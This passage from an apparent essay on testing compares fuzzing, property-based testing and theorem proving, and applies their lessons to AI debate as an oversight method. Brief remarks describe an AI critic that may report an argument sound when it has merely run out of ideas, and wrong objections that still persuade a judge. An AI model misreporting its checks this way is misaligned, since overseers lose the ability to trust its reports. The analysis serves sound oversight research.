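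The researchers also compared fuzzers in pairs. Where the differences in both coverage and bugs were statistically significant, the two measures gave different winners on about 11% of programs. With a very strict test of significance for both, they disagreed on about 4%. When only the difference in coverage had to pass the strict test, they disagreed on 18%. The 18% figure is the most relevant to an engineer whose fuzzers have found no bugs, since the engineer can then compare only coverage. Some disagreement should be expected, though, because even two measures of bug finding, the number of bugs found and the time until the first one, gave rankings that correlated at only 0.67.

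Many of the bugs were in code that the fuzzers had covered early. In the first 15 minutes, a fuzzer covered most of the branches it would cover in 23 hours, and small increases in coverage after that went with large increases in bugs found. Böhme and colleagues cite an earlier random-testing experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which more than half of the bugs turned up in the last two thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

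An older dispute concerns tests that developers write themselves. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured how well such test suites caught artificially inserted bugs. Suites with more coverage caught more bugs, but they also tend to contain more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation between coverage and bugs caught dropped to low to moderate. It Will Never Work in Theory (2021), in a post with the same title as the paper, concluded that most of the predictive value comes from the number of tests.

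Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), who included Holmes, objected to grouping suites by size. Böhme and colleagues report that the group's own experiments found a very strong correlation between coverage and bugs caught. One problem with comparing suites of equal size is that developers raise coverage mainly by adding tests, so fixing the number of tests also removes most of the variation in coverage. If every suite of 100 tests covers between 60% and 62% of a program, luck will largely decide which suite catches more bugs, even if coverage matters a great deal. It is also uncertain whether artificial bugs resemble real ones.

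Records from everyday fuzzing show a link as well, though a loose one. Shirai and colleagues compared OSS-Fuzz sessions that found a bug with sessions that didn't:

| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 52% | 21% |
| Stayed the same | 21% | 61% |
| Fell | 28% | 18% |

Changes to the program probably explain much of this. New code introduces bugs and can raise or lower the coverage percentage. About a fifth of the successful sessions found a bug without any change in coverage.

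### Code that no fuzzer ran

In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, the software that the GNOME desktop uses to play audio and video. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years, but with only two active fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code. By comparison, the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage, and the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers. GitHub blames the low coverage, though it doesn't say which of the 29 bugs were in code that the fuzzers had missed. It also blames developers' belief that a project is safe once someone has enrolled it in OSS-Fuzz. Some enrolled projects fail to compile there, so OSS-Fuzz doesn't fuzz them.

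Anyone who looked at GStreamer's coverage report could have seen the gap, but the gap involving DjVuLibre was harder to spot. Ubuntu's document viewer, Evince, opens PDF files with a library called Poppler, which had 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage. Evince also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an older format for scanned documents, which OSS-Fuzz didn't include. The GitHub researcher found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre. Poppler's coverage figure couldn't have revealed the gap, because it didn't count DjVuLibre's code.

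Engineers also tend to write harnesses for the parts of a program that look most exposed. Exiv2, a library for image metadata, had been in OSS-Fuzz for more than three years when other researchers found new vulnerabilities in it. According to GitHub, this happened because people concentrate on the code that reads files and neglect the code that writes them. Fuzzing also missed a bug in the font library FreeType, according to Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*. Engineers had fuzzed the library heavily for years, but their harnesses didn't use it the way applications did.

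### Code that ran without failing

FFmpeg is an audio and video library that many online services rely on. In 2026 Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old bug in the part that decodes H.264 video. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the relevant line of code five million times without catching the bug.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic explain the defect. Each frame of H.264 video consists of blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, grouped into slices. FFmpeg records which slice each block belongs to in a table whose 16-bit entries can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535. It first fills the table with 65,535, which stands for "no slice yet". It numbers the slices from 0, using a counter that can go much higher. If a frame has 65,536 slices, the last is number 65,535, which FFmpeg can't distinguish from "no slice yet". It then treats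 a block that doesn't exist as part of the picture and writes outside its memory.

Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame. A full high-definition frame contains 8,160 blocks, so it couldn't hold 65,536 slices even if every block were its own slice. The five million executions therefore provided almost no evidence about this bug, because very likely none of them came close to the condition that triggers it. Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at the five million figure, and it benefits from a comparison that makes fuzzers look weak, but even fifty million executions with ordinary slice counts would have missed the bug.

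FFmpeg had another bug of the same age, in its decoder for the MagicYUV format. InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* reports that the decoder accepted slice heights that the format's standard encoder never produces. Files made with that encoder can exercise the decoder thoroughly without triggering the bug.

Several people tried to find out whether a fuzzer could have found a bug in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images. Attackers were already exploiting the bug when Apple's security team reported it in September 2023. To decompress certain images, libwebp builds five lookup tables from data in the file. It reserved memory for 2,954 entries, the most that five valid tables can need. But it wrote each table's entries to memory before finishing its check that the table was valid. If the first four tables were valid and as large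 as possible, an invalid fifth table could run past the end of the reserved memory.

Isosceles reports that OSS-Fuzz had covered this code extensively. After the bug became known, Google released a new fuzzer specifically for the table-building code, and Isosceles ran it for a while without finding the bug. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, by the lead developer of AFL++, describes a test that gave the fuzzer a better chance. SRLabs already knew where the bug was, so it had AFL++ record coverage only in functions on the path to it. It ran several differently configured copies for three days without crashing the program. AFL++ found the bug only when SRLabs gave it a seed file that already contained two thirds of the necessary tables, and even then it took about 40 hours.

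An earlier version of the SRLabs article said that AFL++ could find the bug. SRLabs withdrew the claim after discovering that a partly prepared file had accidentally been included among the seeds. With ordinary seeds, the fuzzer would have had to guess about 20 specific bytes without any feedback. Twenty bytes have 256²⁰ = 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, so a blind guess is about as likely to succeed as Bob is to guess right at 160 splits in a row in the prime-counting debate. More than one combination works, but far too few to make a difference.

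SRLabs fed the finished file to the seven harnesses that libwebp already had, and two of them crashed, so the harnesses weren't at fault this time. OSS-Fuzz could have detected the bug if it had ever produced the right file. Coverage didn't help it do so because the coverage signal didn't show when the fuzzer's tables were approaching the maximum size.

The opposite happened in NSS, Mozilla's encryption library, where Ormandy found a bug in 2021 that should have been easy to catch. To verify a digital signature, NSS copied it into a 2,048-byte buffer without checking that it would fit. Mozilla (2021) rated the vulnerability critical, although Firefox wasn't affected. The original code dated from 2003, and developers repeated the mistake when they added a new type of signature in 2017. Mozilla, OSS-Fuzz and, until 2015, Google's Chrome team had all fuzzed NSS, and coverage of the faulty code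 was good.

Ormandy found that this coverage came from fuzzers that couldn't have triggered the bug. One fuzzer tested the code that turns the bytes of a certificate into objects in memory. It might well have produced an oversized key, but it discarded every object without using it to check a signature. Other fuzzers did run the code that checks signatures, but with fixed certificates written into the harness, so they never tried an oversized key. OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of all these fuzzers into one figure for the whole project, so both pieces of code appeared well tested even though no fuzzer had passed an unusual object from one to the other.

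Ormandy recommended that OSS-Fuzz report coverage separately for each fuzzer, and that the certificate fuzzer use the objects it creates before discarding them. His own fuzzer recorded chains of function calls and recombined pieces of certificates, but he doubted that it found the bug because of these methods. He saw no reason why much simpler fuzzing couldn't have found it years earlier.

### Inputs that the fuzzer wasn't allowed to try

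Fuzzers need to be fast, so they limit the size of each input and the time for each run. AFL, for example, accepts inputs of up to 1 MB. GitHub describes a bug in the XML library libxml2 that occurs only when the input is larger than 2 GB, two thousand times AFL's limit. At that size, a number inside the program becomes too large for the space reserved for it.

A bug in Poppler instead escapes fuzzers because it takes too long to trigger. Poppler counts how many parts of the program are using a piece of memory, and frees the memory when the count drops to zero. The counter has 32 bits, so it returns to zero after 2³² increments, and Poppler can then free memory that is still in use. A demonstration of the bug took 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 increments per second. Fuzzers typically stop a run after 1 to 10 milliseconds. At that speed, the counter would reach at most about 1,000 of the 4.3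 billion increments needed before the run ended.

More machines can't help with bugs like these, because the chance of finding one is zero on every try, not just tiny as it was with libwebp. Raising the limits would make the bugs findable in principle, but a fuzzer that allows 12 hours per run can test very few inputs. GitHub knows of no effective way to find them by fuzzing and recommends other methods, such as reading the code.

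### A failure without a detector

In 2014, researchers discovered a bug in Bash, a program that carries out typed commands on Linux and many other systems. Bash could receive function definitions from other programs. If someone added a command after a definition, Bash ran the command when it should only have stored the definition. The bug became known as Shellshock, and SRLabs cites it as an example of a type of vulnerability that fuzzers don't cover.

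Bash is designed to run commands, so when this happened it didn't crash or access forbidden memory. A fuzzer could have produced such an input, made Bash run the extra command and still recorded a normal run. To detect the bug, it would have needed a check for this particular mistake, such as one that reports an error if Bash runs anything while it should only be reading definitions.

Crash detectors rarely raise false alarms. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier Claude model had found, and all of them turned out to be real, which the researchers credit to tools like AddressSanitizer. But a detector that never raises a false alarm can still miss whole classes of failure. A debate judge could have the same weakness, rejecting every false objection but failing to recognise some kinds of valid ones.

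### Coverage of an argument

The simplest equivalent of coverage for an argument would be the share of its steps that the opponent has questioned. A finer measure could also record which types of objection the opponent has tried against each step, such as "the data are wrong", "the terms are ambiguous" or "the conclusion doesn't follow".

Suppose Alice argues that a new drug cured a larger share of patients than the old one at each of two hospitals, and that it therefore cured a larger share overall. These are the results:

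| | New drug | Old drug |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Hospital 2 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Both together | 39 of 110 (35%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

Alice shows the judge only the percentages for each hospital. Bob asks whether they are correct, and they are. He asks whether both hospitals meant the same thing by "cured", whether they left out any patients, and whether the doctors knew who was getting which drug. Alice has a good answer every time. Bob might even work through a case with 100 patients in each of the four groups to test whether the conclusion follows. In that case the new drug cures 120 of 200 patients and the old one 100, so the reasoning seems sound. After fifty such questions, the record shows that Bob has attacked the step with every type of objection on the list. Alice's conclusion is still false, because the old drug cured more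 than twice as large a share of its patients overall.

The new drug may still be better, if patients at the first hospital were easier to cure and most of them got the old drug. But Alice made a claim about the overall share, and her step from "at each hospital" to "overall" fails when the groups differ enough in size. Bob reached that step fifty times without triggering the flaw, much as the fuzzer ran the web server's division 1,910 times without trying 4,312.

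Suppose he finally asks how many patients were in each group. The transcript then contains the information that refutes Alice, but someone still has to add up the numbers to see the flaw. The judge also has to notice that the totals contradict her claim, and might not if Alice keeps repeating that her drug did better at both hospitals.

A record of questions would still be useful for finding steps that nobody has examined. If Bob has questioned only a fifth of a long argument, we learn very little about the rest from his failure to find a flaw, as with GStreamer. But nobody can list every objection to a step the way a program's edges can be listed from its code. Nobody can list every step either, because arguments rely on unstated assumptions. Like DjVuLibre, these assumptions don't lower the percentage questioned, because they were never part of the total.

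The NSS bug suggests a problem with using several critics. One critic could check that Alice defines "cured" sensibly in her introduction, and another could check the calculations in her results. A combined record would show that both parts had passed, even if the calculations used a different definition and neither critic had compared the two. Separate records for each critic would at least show that nobody had examined both parts together.

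Debates also have length limits, which can exclude refutations just as size and time limits put the 2 GB file beyond AFL's reach. If the shortest refutation of Alice's claim takes forty pages and Bob has two, running the debate a thousand times won't produce it. To expose the flaw, he would have to break the refutation into short exchanges, as in the prime-counting debate, where each split needs only a few words.

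## Property-based testing: how the choice of test cases decides what is found

FFmpeg's faulty line ran five million times without failing because ordinary videos never contained the values that trigger the bug. In property-based testing, the programmer controls the input values directly by choosing or writing the generator that produces them. A badly chosen generator can make thousands of passed tests nearly worthless, and the test report usually looks the same as it would with a good generator.

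### From a property to a small counterexample

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced property-based testing with a library of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. The programmer writes a property as a function that returns true or false. The library runs this function on 100 random inputs by default, starting with small ones and gradually allowing larger ones. It reports either the first input for which the property fails or that every test passed.

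One of their examples concerns reversing lists. If you join two lists and reverse the result, you get the same list as if you reverse each one and join them in the opposite order. Claessen and Hughes also show what happens if the programmer forgets to swap the order and writes

reverse(xs + ys) = reverse(xs) + reverse(ys),

where + joins two lists. QuickCheck refutes this on the first test, with xs = [2] and ys = [−2, 1].

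Random counterexamples are often much larger and harder to understand. Andy Gill, an early user, therefore made QuickCheck look for a smaller one after each failure, which programmers now call shrinking. The library removes items or reduces numbers and runs the test again. As *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) describes it, the first smaller input that also fails becomes the new starting point. For the wrong law about reversal, the main steps could be:

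| xs | ys | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2] | [−2, 1] | [1, −2, 2] | [2, 1, −2] | Fails (original case) |
| [] | [−2, 1] | [1, −2] | [1, −2] | Passes, so discard |
| [2] | [1] | [1, 2] | [2, 1] | Fails, so keep |
| [0] | [1] | [1, 0] | [0, 1] | Fails, so keep |
| [0] | [0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | Passes, so discard |

The test also passes if either remaining item is missing, so shrinking stops at [0] and [1]. In general, there may still be a smaller counterexample that the library can't reach in one step. *SmartCheck* explains that libraries accept this because ruling out a smaller counterexample would require testing every smaller input or proving that none fails.

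### Tests that a precondition throws away

Many properties apply only to some inputs. A function that inserts a number into a sorted list should return a sorted list, but its behavior on an unsorted list doesn't matter. The programmer can state "the list is sorted" as a precondition, and QuickCheck then discards every random list that doesn't meet it.

Ten distinct items have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and only one of them is sorted. Suppose a generator produces lists of 0 to 10 distinct numbers in random order, with each length equally likely. A list of length n survives with probability 1/n!, so about a quarter of all lists survive. On average, 10,000 surviving tests contain:

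| Length of list | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,679 |
| 1 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 1,839 |
| 3 | 613 |
| 4 | 153 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 6 to 10 | 6 |

If the function fails only on lists of eight or more items, the 10,000 tests have about a 10% chance of including such a list. If they include none, the tool still reports "passed 10,000 tests".

Claessen and Hughes saw this in their own tests of an insertion function. When they had QuickCheck print the lengths of the test lists, 49 of the 100 lists were empty, 32 had one item and only 19 had more. They considered the 19 fairly strong evidence that the function worked, but noted that it is easy to write a wrong insertion function that works on lists with at most one item.

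Tests of a unification program misled Claessen and Hughes more seriously. Unification finds values for the variables in two expressions that make the expressions identical. For f(x, 3) and f(2, y), the answer is x = 2 and y = 3. If one expression is just a variable, it can stand for the whole other expression, so the problem is trivial. Two random expressions can rarely be unified otherwise, so over 95% of the tests that met the precondition were trivial. Every property passed, and they called the result "a false sense of security".

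### Generators built for the property

The most direct remedy is a generator that produces only valid inputs. For the insertion function, the generator can make a random list and sort it. If all lengths from 0 to 10 are equally likely, about 2,700 of 10,000 tests use lists of eight or more items. For unification, Claessen and Hughes generated one random expression and replaced parts of it with variables in two ways. Trivial cases fell to 20–25%.

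Shrinking has to respect the precondition too. If a library shrinks the sorted list [1, 5, 8] by reducing the 8 to 4, the result is no longer sorted and the test is wasted. *evaluating shrinking* describes how Hypothesis, a Python library, avoids this. Hypothesis shrinks the random choices fed to the generator and reruns it, so the new input is also valid.

With targeted search, the programmer needs to know less about how to build a valid input. They write a function that scores each input, and the library keeps changes that improve the score. For sorted lists, the score could be the number of pairs in the wrong order, which is at most 45 for ten items. Suppose the library swaps two random neighbours and keeps the swap if the score falls. Any unsorted list has at least one pair of neighbours in the wrong order, so each try lowers the score with probability at least 1/9. Sorting the list therefore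 takes at most 9 × 45 = 405 tries on average, compared with 3.6 million for blind generation.

FuzzChick, a tool for the proof assistant Rocq, adds coverage guidance like AFL's to random generation, so it can sometimes reach valid inputs that random generation alone would almost never produce.

*Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches by inserting bugs by hand into small programs, such as search trees and interpreters for simple languages. A method solved a task only if it found the bug within 60 seconds in every trial, and there were usually ten trials. In Haskell, purpose-built generators solved every task, while QuickCheck with an automatically derived generator solved 124 and failed 43. The purpose-built generators were also significantly faster on 83 of those 124.

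In Rocq experiments on red-black trees, a kind of search tree with strict rules about its shape, simple random generation failed 23 tasks and FuzzChick, which uses coverage guidance, failed 25. Generators that Rocq derived from a formal statement of the precondition failed only 10, and purpose-built generators failed none. Coverage guidance helped more on programs that are supposed to keep secret data from leaking, where random generation hardly ever produced a valid test. Fuzzers found roughly 30 of the inserted bugs in at least one of ten runs, but found fewer than ten bugs consistently in all ten. A single run that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that a bug is absent, even if the fuzzer is capable of finding it.

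Larger inputs don't always help either. One of the bugs appears only if two keys in the test are equal. If the generator picks both at random from 1 to 2n, where n is the number of nodes in the tree, they match on average once in 6 tries for a tree of three nodes and once in 60 for a tree of thirty.

Purpose-built generators did very well in these tests, but the people who wrote them knew the programs and which inputs were valid. A programmer who misunderstands which inputs can occur will build the same mistake into the generator. Claessen and Hughes used QuickCheck to compare two methods for detecting contradictions in logical formulas, and found three bugs. All three came from unstated assumptions about the input, for example that no clause is empty. A generator that followed those assumptions would have missed the bugs.

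### Trying every small case

A library can test every input up to some size instead of sampling. *SmallCheck and Lazy SmallCheck* (2008) introduced two Haskell libraries that do this, raising the limit step by step. The analyser for Alloy, a language for describing software designs, does something similar within a limit called the scope, which an engineer might set at five objects of each kind. Five kinds of link among five objects already allow 2¹²⁵ possible arrangements, so the analyser passes the problem to a solver that can rule out huge numbers of them at once. Logicians use similar searches to find countermodels to conjectures.

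Testers can justify stopping at a small size by the small scope hypothesis, which Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* gives as "most bugs occur at small enough scopes to be checked". For some claims, a proof can replace the hypothesis. One example is the claim that if friendship is always mutual, a friend of a friend is always a friend. Any failure involves at most three people and remains a failure if we ignore everyone else, so checking all groups of up to three people settles the claim for groups of any size. Momtahan proposes a theorem that gives such thresholds for some Alloy formulas, but for most claims no such threshold is available.

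Marinov, Andoni and colleagues tested the hypothesis on ten data structures in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*. They made 200 to 300 altered versions of each program, for instance by replacing one variable with another, and ran them on all valid inputs up to a small size limit. With limits between four and seven, the tests caught over 90% of the altered versions for eight of the structures and about 89% and 90% for the other two. Some of the versions the tests missed weren't faulty, because the change didn't affect what the program did.

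One of their examples shows how a size threshold can arise. To remove an item from a search tree, the program follows a chain of nodes with a loop that should move one node further each time:

```
temp = temp.right      (correct)
temp = left.right      (faulty)
```

The variable `temp` starts equal to `left`, so the two versions do the same thing the first time the loop runs. The second time, the faulty version goes back to the same node and then repeats forever. The loop can't run twice on trees with four nodes or fewer, so no test on them fails, even though they fully cover the removal code. A tree with five nodes can expose the bug.

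Marinov and colleagues also compared exhaustive tests with an equal number of random tests drawn from inputs up to one size larger. The random tests caught fewer faults for five structures, as many for three and more for two. This supports testing small cases thoroughly, but the inserted faults were all small edits to programs that treat large and small inputs similarly. By contrast, Alice's function first fails at a ten-digit x, and FFmpeg's bug needs 65,536 slices in one frame. No feasible exhaustive test that starts from the smallest files would reach that frame.

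Recent results on tensor programs, which calculate with large arrays of numbers, also show many easy bugs and a few hard ones. The tool in *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) looks for differences between programs that should give the same results, checking one position in the output at a time. It found 226 bugs, 218 of them at the first position it sampled. The two rarest affected about 0.3% and 0.1% of positions. The tool's heuristic search found them after checking 32 and 1,289 positions respectively, while checking positions in sequence had still missed them after 668 and 9,083. These percentages cover only bugs that the tool found, so they can't show how many rarer ones it missed.

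The order in which a library tries small inputs also affects what it finds. In Keles and colleagues' experiments, SmallCheck solved 35% of the tasks, while LeanCheck, another library that tries inputs systematically, solved 82%. SmallCheck moved on to large trees much sooner, and few of those were valid. When the researchers listed the trees last among a property's inputs instead of first, SmallCheck solved 17 more tasks, some in milliseconds. The possible inputs were the same, but SmallCheck now reached the failing ones before time ran out.

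### Properties that are too weak

Even a perfect generator can't expose a bug that the property allows. Suppose a programmer tests a sorting function only with the property "the output is sorted". A function that always returns an empty list passes every test. Other wrong functions pass stronger properties. Here are four wrong results for the input [5, 2, 2], whose correct result is [2, 2, 5]:

| Output | Sorted? | Same length? | Same values? | Each value equally often? |
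|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | Yes | No | No | No |
| [0, 0, 0] | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| [2, 5] | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| [2, 5, 5] | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the last property rules out all four. Together with "sorted", it determines the result, but few programs have such a short and complete description.

The property can also be wrong when the program is right. Claessen and Hughes found no errors in their unification program, but found errors in the properties they had written for it. Language models can also write wrong properties, or tests that use only trivial inputs. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) includes instructions for an agent to check whether the code is really claimed to have the property and whether the test uses more than trivial inputs.

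A debate has a weak property if Alice can win just by avoiding contradictions, so the judge has to require an answer specific enough to be wrong. For example, "The drug may help some patients" is nearly impossible to refute, but it doesn't answer which drug is better.

### Which objections a debater tries

An AI debater gets its generator from human text and later training. Reviewers often write that a sample is too small or that correlation isn't causation, so Bob will probably raise such objections often. The preconditions for an objection are that it addresses something Alice claimed and makes sense to the judge. Short objections to single sentences probably meet these preconditions most easily, so they could dominate Bob's attempts, just as short lists dominate the random lists that happen to be sorted.

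Suppose Alice's argument contains 200 claims, and its only flaw is that two of them contradict each other. Bob can examine each claim separately and find nothing wrong. If he picks a pair at random, he is very unlikely to find the contradiction, because there are 19,900 pairs, compared with 190 in an argument of 20 claims. Trainers could count how many of Bob's objections combine two or more claims, much as Claessen and Hughes counted the lengths of their lists. If hardly any do, his failure to find a flaw is only weak evidence that distant parts of the argument don't contradict each other. The trainers could then train a critic specifically to compare claims, although it would still look only where they expected flaws.

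The choice of cases also explains why Bob's test with 100 patients in every group didn't expose Alice's reasoning about the two hospitals. When all groups are the same size, a drug that does better at each hospital always does better overall, so a million such tests would have found nothing. If he instead tries every possible table with one to four patients per group, there are 14⁴ = 38,416 tables, and this is one of them:

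| | New drug | Old drug |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Hospital 2 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Both together | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The judge can check in a few seconds that the new drug did better at each hospital and worse overall. The example refutes the reasoning, though not yet the conclusion about Alice's own patients, and it shows the judge which totals to ask for. A small case like this is also harder to fake than a long objection, because the judge can do the arithmetic.

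*From Prose to Properties* (2026) applies property-based tests to claims in research papers, so small checkable cases may be possible outside ordinary programming. QuickCheck can shrink an input safely because it reruns the property after every change. But if Bob simplifies an objection to a research plan, he may have no such way to check that it is still valid, and the simpler objection could persuade the judge even if it is wrong.

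Sometimes the smallest counterexample is large, but a short argument can replace it. To refute the claim that FFmpeg handles every frame safely, Bob can point out that a real slice can get the number that means "no slice yet", instead of showing the judge a frame with 65,536 slices.

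## Proof search, countermodels and conjectures that failed late

A short argument may refute a claim even when every counterexample to it is enormous. Automated theorem provers search for such arguments. Logicians have proved that many of these provers will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but the proof sets no limit on how long that takes. If a prover has run for a week without success, its user still doesn't know whether a contradiction exists.

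### From a conjecture to a contradiction

To prove a conjecture, most provers assume it is false and search for a contradiction with the premises. The classic method is resolution, which John Alan Robinson published in 1965. Suppose the premises are that every program that reads files has a parser, that every program with a parser has bugs, and that a certain viewer reads files. The conjecture is that the viewer has bugs.

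The prover first negates the conjecture, which gives "the viewer has no bugs". It then rewrites every statement as a clause, a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. "Every program that reads files has a parser" becomes "x doesn't read files, or x has a parser", for any x. The prover then looks for two clauses where one contains a statement and the other contains its negation. It deletes that pair and joins the rest of the two clauses into a new clause.

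| | Clause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x doesn't read files, or x has a parser | Premise |
| 2 | x has no parser, or x has bugs | Premise |
| 3 | The viewer reads files | Premise |
| 4 | The viewer has no bugs | Negated conjecture |
| 5 | The viewer has no parser | 2 and 4 |
| 6 | The viewer doesn't read files | 1 and 5 |
| 7 | (no alternatives left) | 3 and 6 |

The prover gets clause 5 by using unification to set x to "the viewer". Clause 7 cannot be true because it has no alternatives. The premises therefore contradict the negated conjecture, so the conjecture follows from the premises. A proof checker can verify the three steps without information about how the prover found them.

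A proof method is refutation-complete if it derives a contradiction from any contradictory set of statements, given unlimited time. Resolution is refutation-complete for first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". So is superposition, a later method that also handles equations, and the leading provers Vampire and E use it. Completeness requires the prover to choose its steps fairly, meaning it never puts off a possible step forever.

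Suppose we add the premise that every program that reads files has a successor that also reads files. The prover names the successor next(x) and adds the clause "x doesn't read files, or next(x) reads files". From clause 3 it can now derive that next(viewer) reads files, then that next(next(viewer)) does, and so on. If it always continues from its newest clause, it can do this forever. Every step is valid, but it never reaches the contradiction, which is three steps away.

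Provers can avoid this by sometimes choosing the oldest unused clause. In the experiments in *Selecting the Selection* (2016), Vampire used an age-weight ratio of 1:5, choosing one clause for its age for every five it chose for having few symbols. A clause with k older ones ahead of it is then chosen within 6(k + 1) choices. Most choices favor short clauses because the goal is to derive an empty clause.

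### Why no time limit is long enough

No algorithm can calculate, for every set of first-order clauses, a time limit long enough for a prover to find a contradiction if there is one. If one could, a prover could run until the limit, and finding nothing would show that there was no contradiction. We could then decide whether any conjecture follows from its premises. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for first-order logic.

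No algorithm can calculate from a set of clauses a time limit that is always long enough for a proof search to find a contradiction if there is one. We can translate any computer program into clauses that contradict each other exactly when the program eventually stops. Such a time limit would therefore let us determine whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

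This result concerns the worst case. If the clauses contain no variables and only n basic statements, each statement can appear in a clause as it is, negated, or not at all. There are then at most 3ⁿ different clauses worth keeping, so the prover must eventually run out of new ones. This can also happen when the clauses contain variables. Logicians say a prover has reached saturation when it has carried out every possible step. If a refutation-complete prover reaches saturation without finding a contradiction, there isn't one, and the conjecture doesn't follow from the premises.

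Saturation doesn't rule out a proof if the prover skipped steps that might have mattered. Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda (2024) explain in *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction* that some of Vampire's settings make it incomplete. When Vampire runs out of clauses with such settings, it reports "unknown". An AI critic that runs out of ideas is in a similar position, but it may report that the argument is sound.

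Bob can't try every possible objection because there are too many, not because of undecidability. A length limit on the debate makes the number finite, but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 words, and he can try only a tiny share of them.

### Many short attempts

Vampire has more than 200 options for choosing clauses, skipping steps and preparing the input. According to *The Vampire Diary* (2025), the prover's behavior is so chaotic that even experts often guess wrong about which settings suit a problem. Vampire therefore comes with schedules, which are lists of strategies that it runs in turn, each with its own settings and time limit. The approach drew attention in 1997, when Gandalf, a prover that worked this way, unexpectedly won a division of the field's annual competition.

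Bártek and colleagues built schedules for 7,866 problems from TPTP, the standard library of test problems. They spent 20 days on 120 processor cores trying random settings on problems that other strategies hadn't solved, and collected 1,096 strategies. They then built a schedule by repeatedly adding the strategy and running time that solved the most new problems per second.

| Method | Time per problem | Problems solved |
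|---|---|---|
| Vampire's default strategy | 2 minutes | 4,264 |
| Schedule, on the problems used to build it | 2 minutes | 6,449 |
| Schedule, on problems not used to build it | 32 seconds | 5,616 |

The 6,449 figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the strategies based on how well they solved those same problems. For the last row, they repeatedly built a schedule from 80% of the problems, tested it on the rest and scaled the result up to the full set. These schedules still solved 32% more problems than the default strategy in about a quarter of the time. The researchers calculated these numbers by adding up recorded solution times. When they actually ran a longer schedule, it solved 6,612 problems instead of the predicted 6,789.

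The held-out problems come from the same library, so they may resemble the others. *A Higher-Order Vampire* (2024) reports that a schedule built on one part of TPTP also helped with problems from elsewhere, which is some reassurance.

Switching strategies helps because, as *Selecting the Selection* puts it, a strategy "usually solves a problem very fast if at all". That study compared strategies that differed only in which parts of a clause Vampire tried to combine. Between them, the strategies solved 5,908 problems. The best one solved just over 80% of these, and every strategy solved only 1,952.

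Suppose each of ten strategies has a 20% chance of solving a problem in its first second and almost no chance after that. Running one strategy for ten seconds succeeds about 20% of the time. Running all ten for one second each succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, if their failures are independent, but still only about 20% if they all fail on the same problems.

Bártek and colleagues found that 94% of the problems they could solve had at least one strategy that solved them within about a second. This partly reflects their method, because they tried short time limits far more often than long ones and then tuned each strategy for speed. The figure also excludes the 1,070 problems that no strategy solved. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, likewise observes that provers solve most problems quickly and very few slowly. But this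 describes only the problems that provers solve, and some of the others may have proofs that every known strategy would take years to find.

Many of the useful strategies were weak on most problems, and some weren't refutation-complete. For example, switching off the main resolution rule can help if the prover replaces it with a more restricted one. A guarantee of eventual success is little use to someone who will stop after two minutes, so an incomplete strategy that finds short proofs quickly can be the better choice.

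New strategies eventually brought diminishing returns, as extra machines do in fuzzing. The schedule solved 5,403 problems after two hours of searching for strategies, 6,197 after a day and 6,449 after 20 days. Still, Vampire's developers have kept relying on schedules. Vampire won every category of the July 2026 competition, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). A log from the day of the competition, published by TPTP (2026), shows Vampire running a schedule on seven cores with a limit of 180 seconds. The win doesn't show how much the schedule helped, because Vampire differs from its rivals in many other ways.

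For debate, these results suggest giving ten differently trained or instructed critics a minute each instead of giving one critic ten minutes. This would help only if the critics fail on different arguments, and it would help less if critics, unlike provers, often need a long time to find a flaw.

### Searching for a countermodel

If a conjecture doesn't follow from its premises, a prover may run forever. Another kind of program looks for a countermodel, a mathematical structure in which the premises hold and the conjecture fails. Suppose someone conjectures that x * y = y * x whenever the operation * is associative, meaning that (x * y) * z = x * (y * z). A set with two elements, a and b, where x * y is always x, is a countermodel. Both sides of the associative law equal x, so the premise holds, but a * b is a and b * a is b, so the conjecture fails.

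Mace4, a program that competed in the 2026 competition's division for conjectures that don't follow, looks for such structures with one element, then two, then three. The table for an operation on n elements has n² entries, each with n possible values, so there are n^(n²) possible tables. That makes 16 tables for two elements, 19,683 for three, about 4.3 billion for four and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for five. At a million tables a second, trying every table would take 72 minutes for four elements and over 9,000 years for five.

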